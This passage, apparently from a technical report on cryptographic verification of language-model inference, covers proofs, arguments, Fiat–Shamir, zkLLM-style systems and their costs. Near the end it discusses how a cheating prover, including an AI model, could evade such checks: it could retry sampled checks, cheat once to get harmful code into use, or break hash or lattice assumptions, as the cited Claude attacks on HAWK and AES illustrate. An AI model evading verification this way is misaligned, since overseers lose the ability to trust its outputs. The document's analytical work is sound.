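error of the argument ≤ error of the PCP + probability of breaking the commitment + ε

The PCP's error is the same against every prover. The commitment's term depends on how much computing the attacker can do, and ε is a small number that the analyst can choose.

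To derive the bound, we imagine stopping a cheating prover just after it sends the root and running it many times from that point, with new coin tosses each time. This is called *rewinding*. Each run reveals the values at a few places, and together they reveal nearly the whole string. If two runs give different values for the same place, they have produced a collision. Otherwise the root ties the prover to a single string, and no string for a false claim passes the PCP check more often than the PCP's error allows.

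The time these runs take weakens the bound. For a PCP of length ℓ, the analysis requires about ℓ/ε runs, so the commitment has to withstand an attacker that works ℓ/ε times as long as the prover. With a 256-bit hash function, a prover that can do 2⁸⁰ steps and a PCP of length 2⁴⁰, the commitment adds only about 1/2⁹⁶ to the error if the hash function is treated as perfectly random. If we assume only that collisions are as hard to find as in a random function, the best bound of this kind on the added error is about 1/40, ignoring constant factors.

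The second analysis may give 1/40 instead of 1/2⁹⁶ only because it is loose, and the difference does not mean that anyone knows an attack. But Chiesa and colleagues show that a much better bound would also improve the security analysis of Schnorr's protocol, which is far simpler and has been studied by cryptographers since 1989. In practice, designers choose parameters using the optimistic analysis.

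### How an unbounded prover gets away with it

A hash function that turns 64 bytes into 32 has an average of 2²⁵⁶ inputs for each output, so a prover with unlimited computing power doesn't need to build a tree. It can send any 32 bytes as the root and wait for the coin tosses to learn which places the verifier will read. It then picks values that pass the check, just as it could name two different colours, and searches for paths from these values to the root. The prover can freely choose 40 values in each path, and only the last hash has to match the root, so a suitable path almost certainly exists for any value at any place.

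A prover that can't search this thoroughly but can find collisions could still cheat by preparing a tree in which it can open some places in two ways. The hardness assumption therefore has to rule out both the search and finding collisions.

The assumption is slightly odd when the hash function is fixed. SHA-256 has collisions, so there exists a very short program that prints one written into its code, though nobody knows what this program is. *Multi-collision Resistance* explains that theorists avoid the difficulty by picking a function at random from a family, as the verifier does in step 1 of Kilian's protocol. Deployed systems mostly use a single fixed function, so their users assume that nobody will find a collision.

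Micali describes argument systems as deliberately inconsistent, because false claims have accepting proofs but nobody will ever find them. He imagines finding a proof of one's favourite statement written in the sand on a beach. It is good evidence only because the wind and waves have not had nearly enough time to produce a false proof. Someone checking an argument, unlike someone checking a formal proof, therefore has to consider how much computing went into producing it.

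A verifier that guards only against bounded provers can check more claims. An interactive proof can convince a polynomial-time verifier only of claims in PSPACE. Micali's system can convince such a verifier about any computation that takes exponential time, a class that most theorists believe is larger. A weaker prover can prove more than an all-powerful one because it is also less able to cheat, so the verifier can rely on checks that an all-powerful prover would defeat.

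### Removing the conversation

After choosing the hash function, the verifier in Kilian's protocol sends only coin tosses. In Micali's version, the prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses the result as the coin tosses. It then works out which places the tosses select and puts the root, the values at those places and their paths into a single message. Anyone can check this message later by computing the same hash. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had used the same idea in 1986 to turn an exchange of messages into a digital signature, so cryptographers call the step the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*.

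The prover still has to fix its string before it learns the questions, because any change to the string changes the root and therefore the questions. In a protocol with many rounds, such as GKR, the prover gets each challenge by hashing everything up to that point. If a designer leaves something out of the hash, the prover may be able to choose that part after seeing the challenge. Omissions of this kind have broken several deployed systems.

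Even with a correct hash, the Fiat–Shamir transformation lets the prover try again as often as it likes. In a live conversation, a verifier that catches a false answer can stop dealing with the prover. A prover that works alone can keep altering its string, computing a new root and looking at the new questions until it gets some that it can answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, it needs about 2ᵏ attempts, so forty bits of statistical soundness give only forty bits of computational security.

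The parameters therefore have to be much stricter. In the example with a trillion places, the verifier would need about 128 checks instead of 80, and the message would grow to 1.7 megabytes. The GKR example with 1.7 billion gates used a field of 2⁶¹ elements, where a challenge in a sum-check round lets a cheating prover escape detection with probability up to 2/2⁶¹. A prover that computes its own challenges would find such a challenge after about 2⁶⁰ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take about one second, so the field would have to be far larger.

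Micali proved his system sound in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a black box that gives a fresh random answer to each new query and the same answer when a query is repeated. In this model, the proof needs no unproved assumption, and the only limit on a cheating prover is the number of queries it makes. A prover that makes 2^(ck) queries succeeds in cheating with probability at most 2^(−c′k), where k is the security parameter and c and c′ are fixed positive numbers.

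A real hash function is a short public program, not a random oracle. Cryptographers who substitute it for a random oracle rely on a heuristic, which gives less assurance than a hardness assumption such as "nobody can find a collision". Chiesa and colleagues note that the Fiat–Shamir transformation has been proven secure in general only in the random oracle model. The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* warns that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure in reality.

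### What a modern argument assumes

Most modern succinct arguments have the same three layers as Micali's. The core is a protocol such as a PCP or sum-check, which needs no hardness assumption and is sound against every prover that cannot change its string. A commitment then stops the prover from changing the string. Finally, the Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the interaction but relies on the random-oracle heuristic. A verifier that stays online to interact with the prover can skip this last step and avoid the heuristic.

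Many systems use a *polynomial commitment*, which lets the prover commit to a polynomial and later prove its value at one point. This works well with GKR, which ends with a claim about the value of the input's extension at a single random point. If a company has committed to the extension of its weights, it can open the commitment at that point, so the verifier no longer has to read the weights.

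The hardness assumption depends on how the designer builds the commitment:

| Basis of the commitment | Problem that has to be hard | Other things to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | finding two strings with the same hash | messages are fairly long; no large quantum speed-up is known |
| Discrete logarithms | finding x from g and gˣ in a suitable group | a large quantum computer could solve it |
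| Pairings | similar problems in groups with an extra operation that multiplies two hidden exponents | very short messages; a large quantum computer could solve them |
| Lattices | finding unusually short vectors in a high-dimensional grid | no efficient quantum attack is known |

If discrete logarithms are hard to compute, a prover can commit to a list of numbers w₁, w₂, … with one group element, g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · …, where the g's are public. Anyone who finds two different lists with the same product has found a relation between the g's and can use it to compute discrete logarithms.

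Pairing-based polynomial commitments usually need a setup as well. Someone picks a secret number s, publishes g raised to the powers s, s², s³ and so on, and deletes s. Anyone who kept s could open commitments to false values, no matter how hard the underlying problems are. Projects often let many people contribute to s, so the system is safe if at least one of them deletes their share.

Layering lets a designer replace one part of the system. If somebody found a fast way to compute discrete logarithms, the designer could switch to a commitment based on hash functions or lattices and keep much of the core. An error in the core is worse, because it can let even a prover with an ordinary laptop cheat, whatever commitment the designer uses.

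### Why proofs are unlikely to be as short

Proofs can also be short. The GKR proof for 1.7 billion gates took only 135 kilobytes, but the verifier needed the complete input. Many useful claims in NP, such as "there are weights with this root that give this output", concern evidence that the verifier doesn't have. To prove that claim with GKR, the company would first have to send the 17 gigabytes of weights, while under Kilian's protocol the number of bytes it sends grows only as a power of the logarithm of the evidence's length.

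Goldreich and Håstad (1997) gave strong evidence in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* that no proof can do this for all of NP. They showed that if a problem has an interactive proof in which the two parties exchange at most c bits in total, a randomised algorithm can solve the problem without any prover in time 2^O(c) times a polynomial in the input length.

The algorithm searches the tree of all possible conversations, which contains fewer than 2^(c+1) partial conversations if c bits are exchanged. On the prover's turns it picks the message that gives the best chance of acceptance, and on the verifier's turns it averages over the verifier's coin tosses. There may be too many coin tosses to try them all, but a random sample of about c · 2ᶜ is enough. The result is approximately the best prover's chance of success, which is high if the claim is true and low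 if it is false, because the soundness of a proof covers even the best prover.

If every problem in NP had a proof with logarithmically many bits, this algorithm would solve all of them in polynomial time. If the proofs instead had a fixed power of log n bits, as in Kilian's protocol, the algorithm would take time 2 to a power of log n, which is still much faster than researchers believe possible. The argument does not apply to Kilian's protocol, because the best prover there can find collisions and get false claims accepted, so its chance of success does not show whether a claim is true.

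In the graph game from the beginning, the prover sends only one bit per round, yet nobody knows a fast way to solve that problem without a prover. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, showed that the hardest problems in NP are unlikely to have proofs with so little communication from the prover, even if the verifier can send as much as it likes. If the prover needs only b bits to show that a formula has a solution, then there is also a proof with a constant number of rounds that a formula has *no* solution, in which the verifier's running time is exponential in b. For b around log n, this would contradict the widely held belief that no such proof has an efficient verifier. If the honest prover also always succeeds, every unsolvable formula would even have a short written certificate that it has no solution.

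These results depend on unproved beliefs about complexity, just as arguments depend on hardness assumptions. They also concern whole classes of problems and imply little about particular lengths. When c is a million bits, an algorithm that takes 2^1,000,000 steps does not contradict those beliefs, so a short proof may exist for some specific claim about a neural network. But a designer should not expect a general method for turning gigabytes of unseen evidence into a short proof.

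Arguments can also take fewer rounds than proofs. Chen and colleagues give a proof and an argument for computations that consult a human judge or a database. The number of rounds in the proof grows with the depth of the circuit and the number of stages at which it consults the judge, while the argument takes a constant number of rounds.

### Which assumptions can support a single short message

Kilian's interactive protocol is secure if collisions are hard to find. There is a barrier to proving the same of a *SNARG*, a succinct non-interactive argument, and it concerns *falsifiable* assumptions. An assumption is falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has won. For example, the referee can check an attempt to factor a number by multiplying the factors. Nearly all common assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable.

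*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) ruled out the usual way of basing a SNARG for all of NP on a falsifiable assumption. Cryptographers normally write a *black-box reduction*, an algorithm that wins the assumption's game by running any successful cheating prover as a subroutine. Suppose a cheating prover with unlimited computing power outputs false claims with accepting arguments. Because the arguments are short, this prover can choose its outputs so that no efficient algorithm can tell them from true claims with honest arguments. But anyone can produce true claims with honest arguments efficiently, by picking the evidence first. If the reduction wins the game with the cheating prover, it also wins with these true claims and honest arguments instead. An efficient algorithm can therefore win the game without a cheating prover,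 which means the assumption is false.

SNARGs may still be secure despite this barrier, but their security needs a different kind of justification, such as the random oracle model or an assumption that no referee can test. The barrier does not cover claims that one can settle by rerunning a computation, and cryptographers have built SNARGs for those from standard lattice assumptions. Such claims include execution claims about public weights, but generally not those about secret weights.

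The original result applies when the prover may choose its false claim after seeing the system's public parameters. Chen and Jin's *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (2026) partly extends it to claims fixed in advance, for systems whose public parameters are shorter than the evidence. For general SNARGs, the extension relies on an assumption about pseudorandom generators and covers only reductions that call the cheating prover a fixed number of times, with all calls decided beforehand. But Chen and Jin observe that the reductions for all known constructions from the usual polynomial-strength versions of standard assumptions call the prover just once.

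### Keeping the weights secret

In the colouring game, the prover can shuffle the three colours before every round and commit again. The verifier then sees two random different colours each time. It could have made these up itself, so it learns only that a valid colouring exists. Protocols with this property are *zero-knowledge*. Any claim in NP can be rewritten as a colouring puzzle, so a company can use the same idea to prove a claim about its weights without revealing them.

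This requires a commitment that is *hiding* as well as binding, so that nobody can learn the committed string from it. A plain Merkle tree isn't hiding, because opening block c also reveals its neighbour d. The company can fix this by adding random bytes to each block and hashing the result before building the tree.

Both proofs and arguments can be zero-knowledge, but they differ in what depends on the hardness assumption. Goldreich and Håstad point out that the hardest problems in NP probably have no proofs that are zero-knowledge against a verifier with unlimited computing power, but do have such arguments if factoring is hard. If a proof of this kind of claim involves a model's secret weights, somebody could therefore record the conversation and extract information about the weights decades later with a better algorithm. An argument can keep the weights secret unconditionally, but the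 verifier risks the prover breaking the assumption in time to cheat.

### A claim that is almost always true

Suppose a company publishes the root of its weights and later offers a proof of the claim "there is a weight file with this root that gives this output on this input". This claim is true for practically any output, so its truth does not show that the output came from the company's model.

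The weight file has about 137 billion bits and the root has 256, so a huge number of files share each root. Some files with the published root almost certainly give the output in question. One could train a model to give that output on this single example, with some weights fixed at zero so that one part of the network doesn't affect the result. The weights inside the disconnected part can take any values without changing the output, but they still affect the root. A thousand free bits make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different files, and there are only 2²⁵⁶ roots, so some of these files almost certainly have the published root.

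Statistical soundness only limits how often the verifier accepts false claims. If no false claims exist, a verifier that accepts every claim without checking it has a soundness error of zero. In that case, statistical soundness does not protect the customer from a company that ran a cheaper model.

The customer needs evidence that the company *knows* a suitable weight file. Cryptographers define knowledge using an *extractor*, an efficient algorithm that can run the prover, rewind it and ask it different questions. A protocol is an *argument of knowledge* if the extractor can recover what the prover claims to know from any bounded prover that convinces the verifier with more than a small probability.

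In Schnorr's protocol, for example, the prover claims to know the secret exponent x for which 2ˣ = 13, where results wrap around at 23. It picks a random number k and sends 2ᵏ. The verifier sends a challenge c, and the prover answers with k + cx, where exponents wrap around at 11. Suppose the prover answers the challenge 4 with 9. The extractor rewinds the prover to just after its first message, sends the challenge 6 instead and gets the answer 1. Since k is the same both times, subtracting the answers gives 4x − 6x = 9 − 1, so x = −4, which wraps around to 7. This is correct, because 2⁷ is 128, which wraps around to 13. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, so it never gets two answers with the same k and does not learn x.

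Chiesa and colleagues give an extractor for Kilian's protocol that rewinds the prover in the same way until it has assembled nearly the whole PCP. It then recovers the evidence from the PCP, if the PCP is of a type that allows this. Extraction is harder for single-message arguments, because there is no conversation to rewind. *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* (Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) shows that without a random oracle, succinct single-message arguments cannot have an extractor that treats the prover as a black box. In the random oracle model, the extractor can instead observe which strings the prover hashes.

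Suppose an independent evaluator tested a weight file W and computed its root, and the company later convinces a customer with an argument of knowledge. The extractor could then obtain from the company's program a weight file W′ that has the same root and gives the claimed output. If W′ differed from W, the two files would form a collision, found with a feasible amount of computing. As long as nobody can find collisions, W′ must be W, so the output is the one the tested model gives.

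This reasoning fails for a prover with unlimited computing power. Such a prover can find other weight files with the same root by trying all possible files, so even a perfect test of its knowledge would not show that the output came from W. A statistically sound proof can rule out the use of another file only if the claim refers to the weights themselves instead of their short hash, and then the verifier has to read them.

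## What does each kind of check cost on a real neural network?

Every system in this section checks an execution claim, so it accepts a wrong answer if the model produced that answer. The protocols described so far work on exact additions and multiplications in a finite field, so a designer must first rewrite the network in that form.

### From a neural network to field arithmetic

A trained network stores its weights as fractions. To move them into a finite field, the designer multiplies them by a constant and rounds, so with a constant of 16 the weight 0.73 becomes 12. A larger constant loses less precision but produces larger numbers, and those too large for the field wrap around. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) measured this trade-off on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network misread 18.8% of the validation images with a constant of 4 for both inputs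 and weights, and 3.6% with a constant of 16. With a constant of 64, some values reached 5.6 × 10²¹, too large for a field of 2⁶¹ elements.

Wrapping also helps a cheating prover, because an equation can hold in the field without holding for ordinary whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a field of only about 2³¹ elements because arithmetic on such small numbers is fast. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so the design must include bounds showing that no step wraps around.

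Sum-check takes care of the matrix products. If Z = WY, the multilinear extensions of the three matrices satisfy

Z(q, r) = Σ W(q, j) · Y(j, r)

where j runs over the binary labels of W's columns. With 4,096 columns a label has 12 bits, so sum-check takes 12 rounds. It leaves one claim about W and one about Y, which is the output of the previous layer, and the protocol continues from there back to the input. Unlike in Freivalds' check, the verifier never has to receive the intermediate results. The prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, which is far smaller than the number of multiplications.

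Between the matrix products, networks apply functions that are not polynomials. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into probabilities. A designer can replace these functions with polynomials such as x², or list their values in a table and have the prover show that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

A widely used method for this, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 3, 4 and 5, and the prover looked up 3 twice and 5 once. Then, for every X where the fractions are defined,

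1/(X−3) + 1/(X−3) + 1/(X−5) = 2/(X−3) + 0/(X−4) + 1/(X−5)

If the prover had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(X−7), and no numerators on the right could match it. The verifier therefore compares the two sums at a random X. For pairs, it first uses a random challenge to combine input and output into one number. The method fails if there are too many lookups, because in a field with a prime number p of elements, p copies of 1/(X−7) add up to zero. Solberg's largest proof contains about a trillion lookups in a field of about two billion elements, so it splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰.

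Tables can also get too large, since one with a row for every 24-bit input has 16.8 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. This is easy for the exponential function because e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, so two tables of 4,096 rows each can replace the large one.

### An interactive proof for small networks

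SafetyNets is an interactive proof, so it needs no hardness assumption. Its soundness error is below 1/2³⁰ against every prover. Ghodsi and colleagues tested it on networks that read digits and on a speech-sound recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each.

Each neuron must square its input instead of applying ReLU, and layers that shrink an image must add neighbouring values instead of taking the largest. The client has to know all the weights and compute the final softmax itself. After rounding, the error rate was 0.63% on ordinary digits and 25.7% on speech.

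For batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, checking the speech network was 8 to 82 times faster for the client than running it. The server took 5% longer than it did to run the same network without the proof, using field arithmetic on a laptop processor in both cases. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes during the protocol. The slowdown would be larger for a provider that would otherwise use fast floating-point arithmetic on a GPU.

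This design does not extend to language models. Squaring a number doubles its length, so even without any weights, an 8-bit input could grow to 8,000 bits after ten layers. Llama-2-70B has 80 blocks, each with its own softmax. Rounding between layers would keep the numbers small, but it requires lookups. The prover could keep statistical soundness by sending every looked-up value in full, but there are far too many to send. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens involves more than 100 billion field elements. The systems for language models are arguments because they make the prover commit to these values instead.

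### Succinct arguments for language models

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM proved runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters. It uses sum-check for the matrix products, lookups for other functions and a special protocol for attention, the step that computes how much each earlier token matters. Solberg reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-13B on 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights.

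The 803-second proof covers 2,048 tokens, so proving a finished text takes less than 15 minutes if the prompt and answer fit within that length. The provider commits to the weights only once. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving at these speeds, but that estimate wrongly multiplies both times by 2,000.

Other systems prove smaller models on ordinary processors. For GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters, *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system on the same hardware. In *zkGPT*, Solberg, Qu, Sun and colleagues report about 22 seconds.

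The table shows some of the larger systems. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, timed zkLLM again on a consumer graphics card and took the proof size from the original zkLLM paper. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, proved all of TinyLlama, but only for a context of eight tokens. The figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg. FlashProve's model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token uses only some of the weights.

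| System and model | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size | Hardware | Assumption about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM: Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB | RTX 3090 GPU | pairing-friendly groups |
| Lim and Yong: TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters, 8 tokens | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 26 MiB | 128-core server | pairings |
| Solberg: Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 135 MiB | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | hash functions |
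| Solberg: Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 40.2 s | 346 MiB | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | hash functions |
| FlashProve: Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters (16 billion used per token), 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | 223 s for all 24 | – | 18.8 MB per request | H100 GPU | hash functions |

Solberg calculates that zkLLM took 30 picoseconds per parameter per token, FlashProve 0.56 (counting only the parameters each token uses), and Sable between 0.48 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the improvement comes from faster GPUs. The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and any random sampling, whereas a FlashProve proof by default covers only the one token that follows a window of text.

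Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg estimates that a company with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 Sable proofs, so for now Sable suits open models and auditors. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) avoids such a limit by masking the weights with fresh random values in every proof.

### Compared with an ordinary run

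Solberg's 4,096-token proof takes 50 times as long as running the same integer version of the model, and about 90 times as long as a fast 8-bit floating-point version. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

These ratios are for a long prompt followed by only 16 generated tokens. A model takes longer to generate tokens than to read them, because it reads many at once but generates them one at a time. Proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. Solberg's software generates 26.6 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, so an answer of about 4,000 tokens would take around 150 seconds, longer than the 122 seconds needed to prove 4,096 tokens. If the provider serves 32 customers at once, the same GPU generates 412 tokens per second, and proving an answer takes about twelve times as much GPU time as writing it.

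A slow implementation of the model can also make the proof look fast by comparison. In Lim and Yong's run of Llama-2-70B, computing the answer in integers took more than thirty times as long as generating a partial proof of it.

The slowest operations to prove differ from the slowest operations in an ordinary run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proofs of training, breaks down the proving time for four models with between one and two billion parameters. With 512 tokens, the main matrix products took 4 to 6 of the 41 to 59 seconds, while softmax took 56 to 64% of the total. Each attention head has a grid of 512 × 512 scores, so a layer with 32 heads applies softmax to over eight million numbers.

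For short texts, proving time depends more on the work on the weights than on the length of the text. Lim and Yong's proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds when they doubled the context from 8 to 16 tokens, and they proved twelve short requests together in 182 seconds. The work for attention grows with the square of the length, and at 16,384 tokens it is about half of Sable's total work. Solberg's attempt at about 32,000 tokens ran out of memory on a 96-gigabyte GPU.

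### Two honest machines can disagree

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which makes exact checks difficult. A common 16-bit format can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a machine adds 2,048 + 1 + 1 from left to right, it rounds back to 2,048 after each step. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 2,050. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. Tiny rounding differences can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on the changed one. Anyone who compares two providers' runs has the same problem.

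Solberg, Lim and Yong, and FlashProve avoid it by defining an integer version of the model that gives the same result on every machine. The proof applies only to this version, so the provider has to serve it to customers too. When both always choose the most likely token, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. If a provider served the original but proved the integer version, the two would disagree at about one position in seven.

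An integer version of a model can produce different tokens from the original and still answer about as well. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). But Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama produced nonsense because it rounded some intermediate values to 12 bits. Keeping about 24 bits fixed this. A proof system would have accepted an honest proof that the nonsense was computed correctly, so a customer also needs evidence that the integer version is as good as the advertised model.

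### Checking one random path

Anchuri and colleagues avoid proving every operation. The provider commits to the model's weights once with a Merkle tree. After answering a question, it also commits to the *trace*, the list of all values the neurons produced.

The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer. The prover opens that neuron's value, the values of all neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, and the verifier recomputes the neuron. The verifier then picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check on it, moving back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Anchuri and colleagues first tried checking isolated neurons, but two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

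zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. On the same machine, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, each opening took 0.007 milliseconds on average, and verification took 12.4 milliseconds. This commit-and-open proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes, and it reveals some of the weights.

What the check guarantees depends on how the prover cheats. Anchuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

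| Notion | What a cheating prover may do | Support for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Other-model soundness | run a different model and commit to its real trace | a theorem whose conditions they tested by experiment |
| Strong other-model soundness | run a different model and invent a trace | several attacks failed |
| Full soundness | give any output with any trace | still an open problem for language models |

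The theorem needs two conditions. Models with clearly different outputs must almost always have clearly different traces, and the path check must almost always detect the difference. The soundness error is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Anchuri and colleagues tested this by comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model on 25 texts. The average difference rose from 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last, so any tolerance for honest rounding errors must be small. For the second notion, they tried to forge traces by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks. None of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

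A simpler attack shows why full soundness is harder. The prover changes the value of a single neuron and computes everything after it correctly, so only that neuron fails its check. If its layer has 4,096 neurons, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. Catching the change with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths. If the paths didn't overlap, their openings would total about 40 gigabytes, roughly three times the size of the model.

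### A third kind of guarantee

Proofs are secure against every prover and arguments against every computationally bounded one, but the path check is secure only against provers that cheat in certain ways. Its security depends on measurements of neural networks as well as on the security of the hash function. To cheat successfully in Kilian's protocol, a prover must either get lucky or break the commitment, but a clever forger could defeat the path check without doing either.

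Lim and Yong also use sampling. They divide the computation into chunks, commit to the values at every boundary, and give a full cryptographic proof of the first chunk, the last chunk and a few random ones in between. For Llama-2-70B, they proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds. This method can catch any kind of cheating by a computationally bounded prover, but a single false chunk between the first and last has only a 3/161 chance (less than 2%) of being sampled.

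In both systems, the verifier should choose the sample after the prover has committed. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover could retry until the sample misses the false part. In Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

A small chance of detection can be enough against a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much. If each check has a 1% chance of catching it, it escapes 300 independent checks only about 5% of the time. Penalties also help, since a provider that saves one cent per request by cheating and is caught once in a thousand requests loses money on average if the penalty is more than ten dollars.

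This reasoning fails if the prover needs to cheat only once, for example to get a single piece of harmful code into use. Most such attempts would go unnoticed, and a later penalty would not undo the damage. The penalty may not deter an AI model at all if it falls on the company that runs the model.

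## Could a capable model break the assumptions behind an argument?

The systems that prove whole runs of language models are arguments, so a prover that could find hash collisions or compute discrete logarithms could get false claims accepted. To do either, it would need enough computing power to run the known attacks, or a better attack. We can roughly estimate how much computing power an AI company has, but nobody knows how to predict which algorithms a future model might discover.

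### How far computing power alone would get a prover

A *generic* attack tries inputs without using the hash function's internal structure. A prover needs about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, evaluations to find a collision in SHA-256 this way. The largest AI training run with a published estimate as of September 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Even if a single operation could evaluate the hash function, the attack would take as much computing as 680 billion such runs.

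A smaller search is very unlikely to succeed by luck. T inputs form about T²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so the chance of finding a collision after T evaluations is about T²/2²⁵⁷. For T = 5 × 10²⁶, this is about one in 10²⁴.

Computers will get faster, but finding a SHA-256 collision would take far more computation than today's largest training run. One evaluation of SHA-256 takes a few thousand simple operations. If it takes 3,000, and the computation used in the largest training run quadruples every year, then around 2050 a single run could use enough computation to find one collision.

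Designers who choose a lower security level have a much smaller safety margin. The table counts only one operation per attempt, which favors the attacker.

| Security level | Attempts needed | Training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1/400 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,500 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 680 billion |

At 3,000 operations per attempt, breaking 80-bit security would take as much computation as about seven of these training runs, which a large company or a government could afford. At 128 bits, computing power alone is no threat for the foreseeable future.

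### Why better algorithms are a separate danger

The figure of 2¹²⁸ attempts assumes that an attacker tries inputs blindly, and a cleverer method could take far fewer. For MD5, a 1991 hash function with 128-bit fingerprints, a blind search for a collision would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions by tracking how chosen differences between two inputs pass through MD5's steps. Later versions of the attack take seconds on a laptop.

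The attack may also use mathematics that has long been available. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack ran in about an hour and built on a theorem from 1997.

Experts may fail to break a scheme for twenty years because no fast attack exists, or because the attack is too hard for people to find. The difference hardly matters when the attackers are human, but a model that is better at mathematics than anyone who has tried could find an attack that people missed. The record of human failure is weak evidence that such a model would fail too.

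Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Cryptanalysis, the search for attacks on cryptographic schemes, provides more direct evidence, because proving a theorem is a different task from breaking a hash function.

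### Attacks that models found in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several attacks by Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. The most damaging one is against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of review over two years in a NIST competition.

HAWK relies on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the rotation that turns one grid into another. Researchers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a hidden symmetry of HAWK's grid, meaning a way to move the grid so that it lands exactly on itself, like a quarter turn of a chessboard pattern. They did not know whether anyone could find a useful symmetry efficiently, but Mythos found one.

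For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management. One of the model's parallel copies rejected the main idea as infeasible before another made it work.

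HAWK's designers published HAWK-256, a weakened version, as a challenge and did not propose it for use. The attack still takes exponential time and remains impractical against HAWK with larger keys. Restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which would remove most of HAWK's efficiency advantage. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST has since dropped HAWK from consideration.

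Mythos's other main result is an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its security margin. The best earlier attacks of this type on seven rounds had to try 256 possible values and look up each one in a huge table. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but after further improvements the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than before.

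The attack is still nowhere near practical. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes in his blog Cryptography Engineering that it needs 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, after the attacker has persuaded someone to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the secret key. He also doubts how much of the speed-up would survive in a real implementation, since nobody can run the attack. Each added round from five to seven makes AES much harder to attack, so an attack on seven of its ten rounds does not mean that it is 70% broken. The best attacks on five, six and seven rounds listed in *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) take about 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

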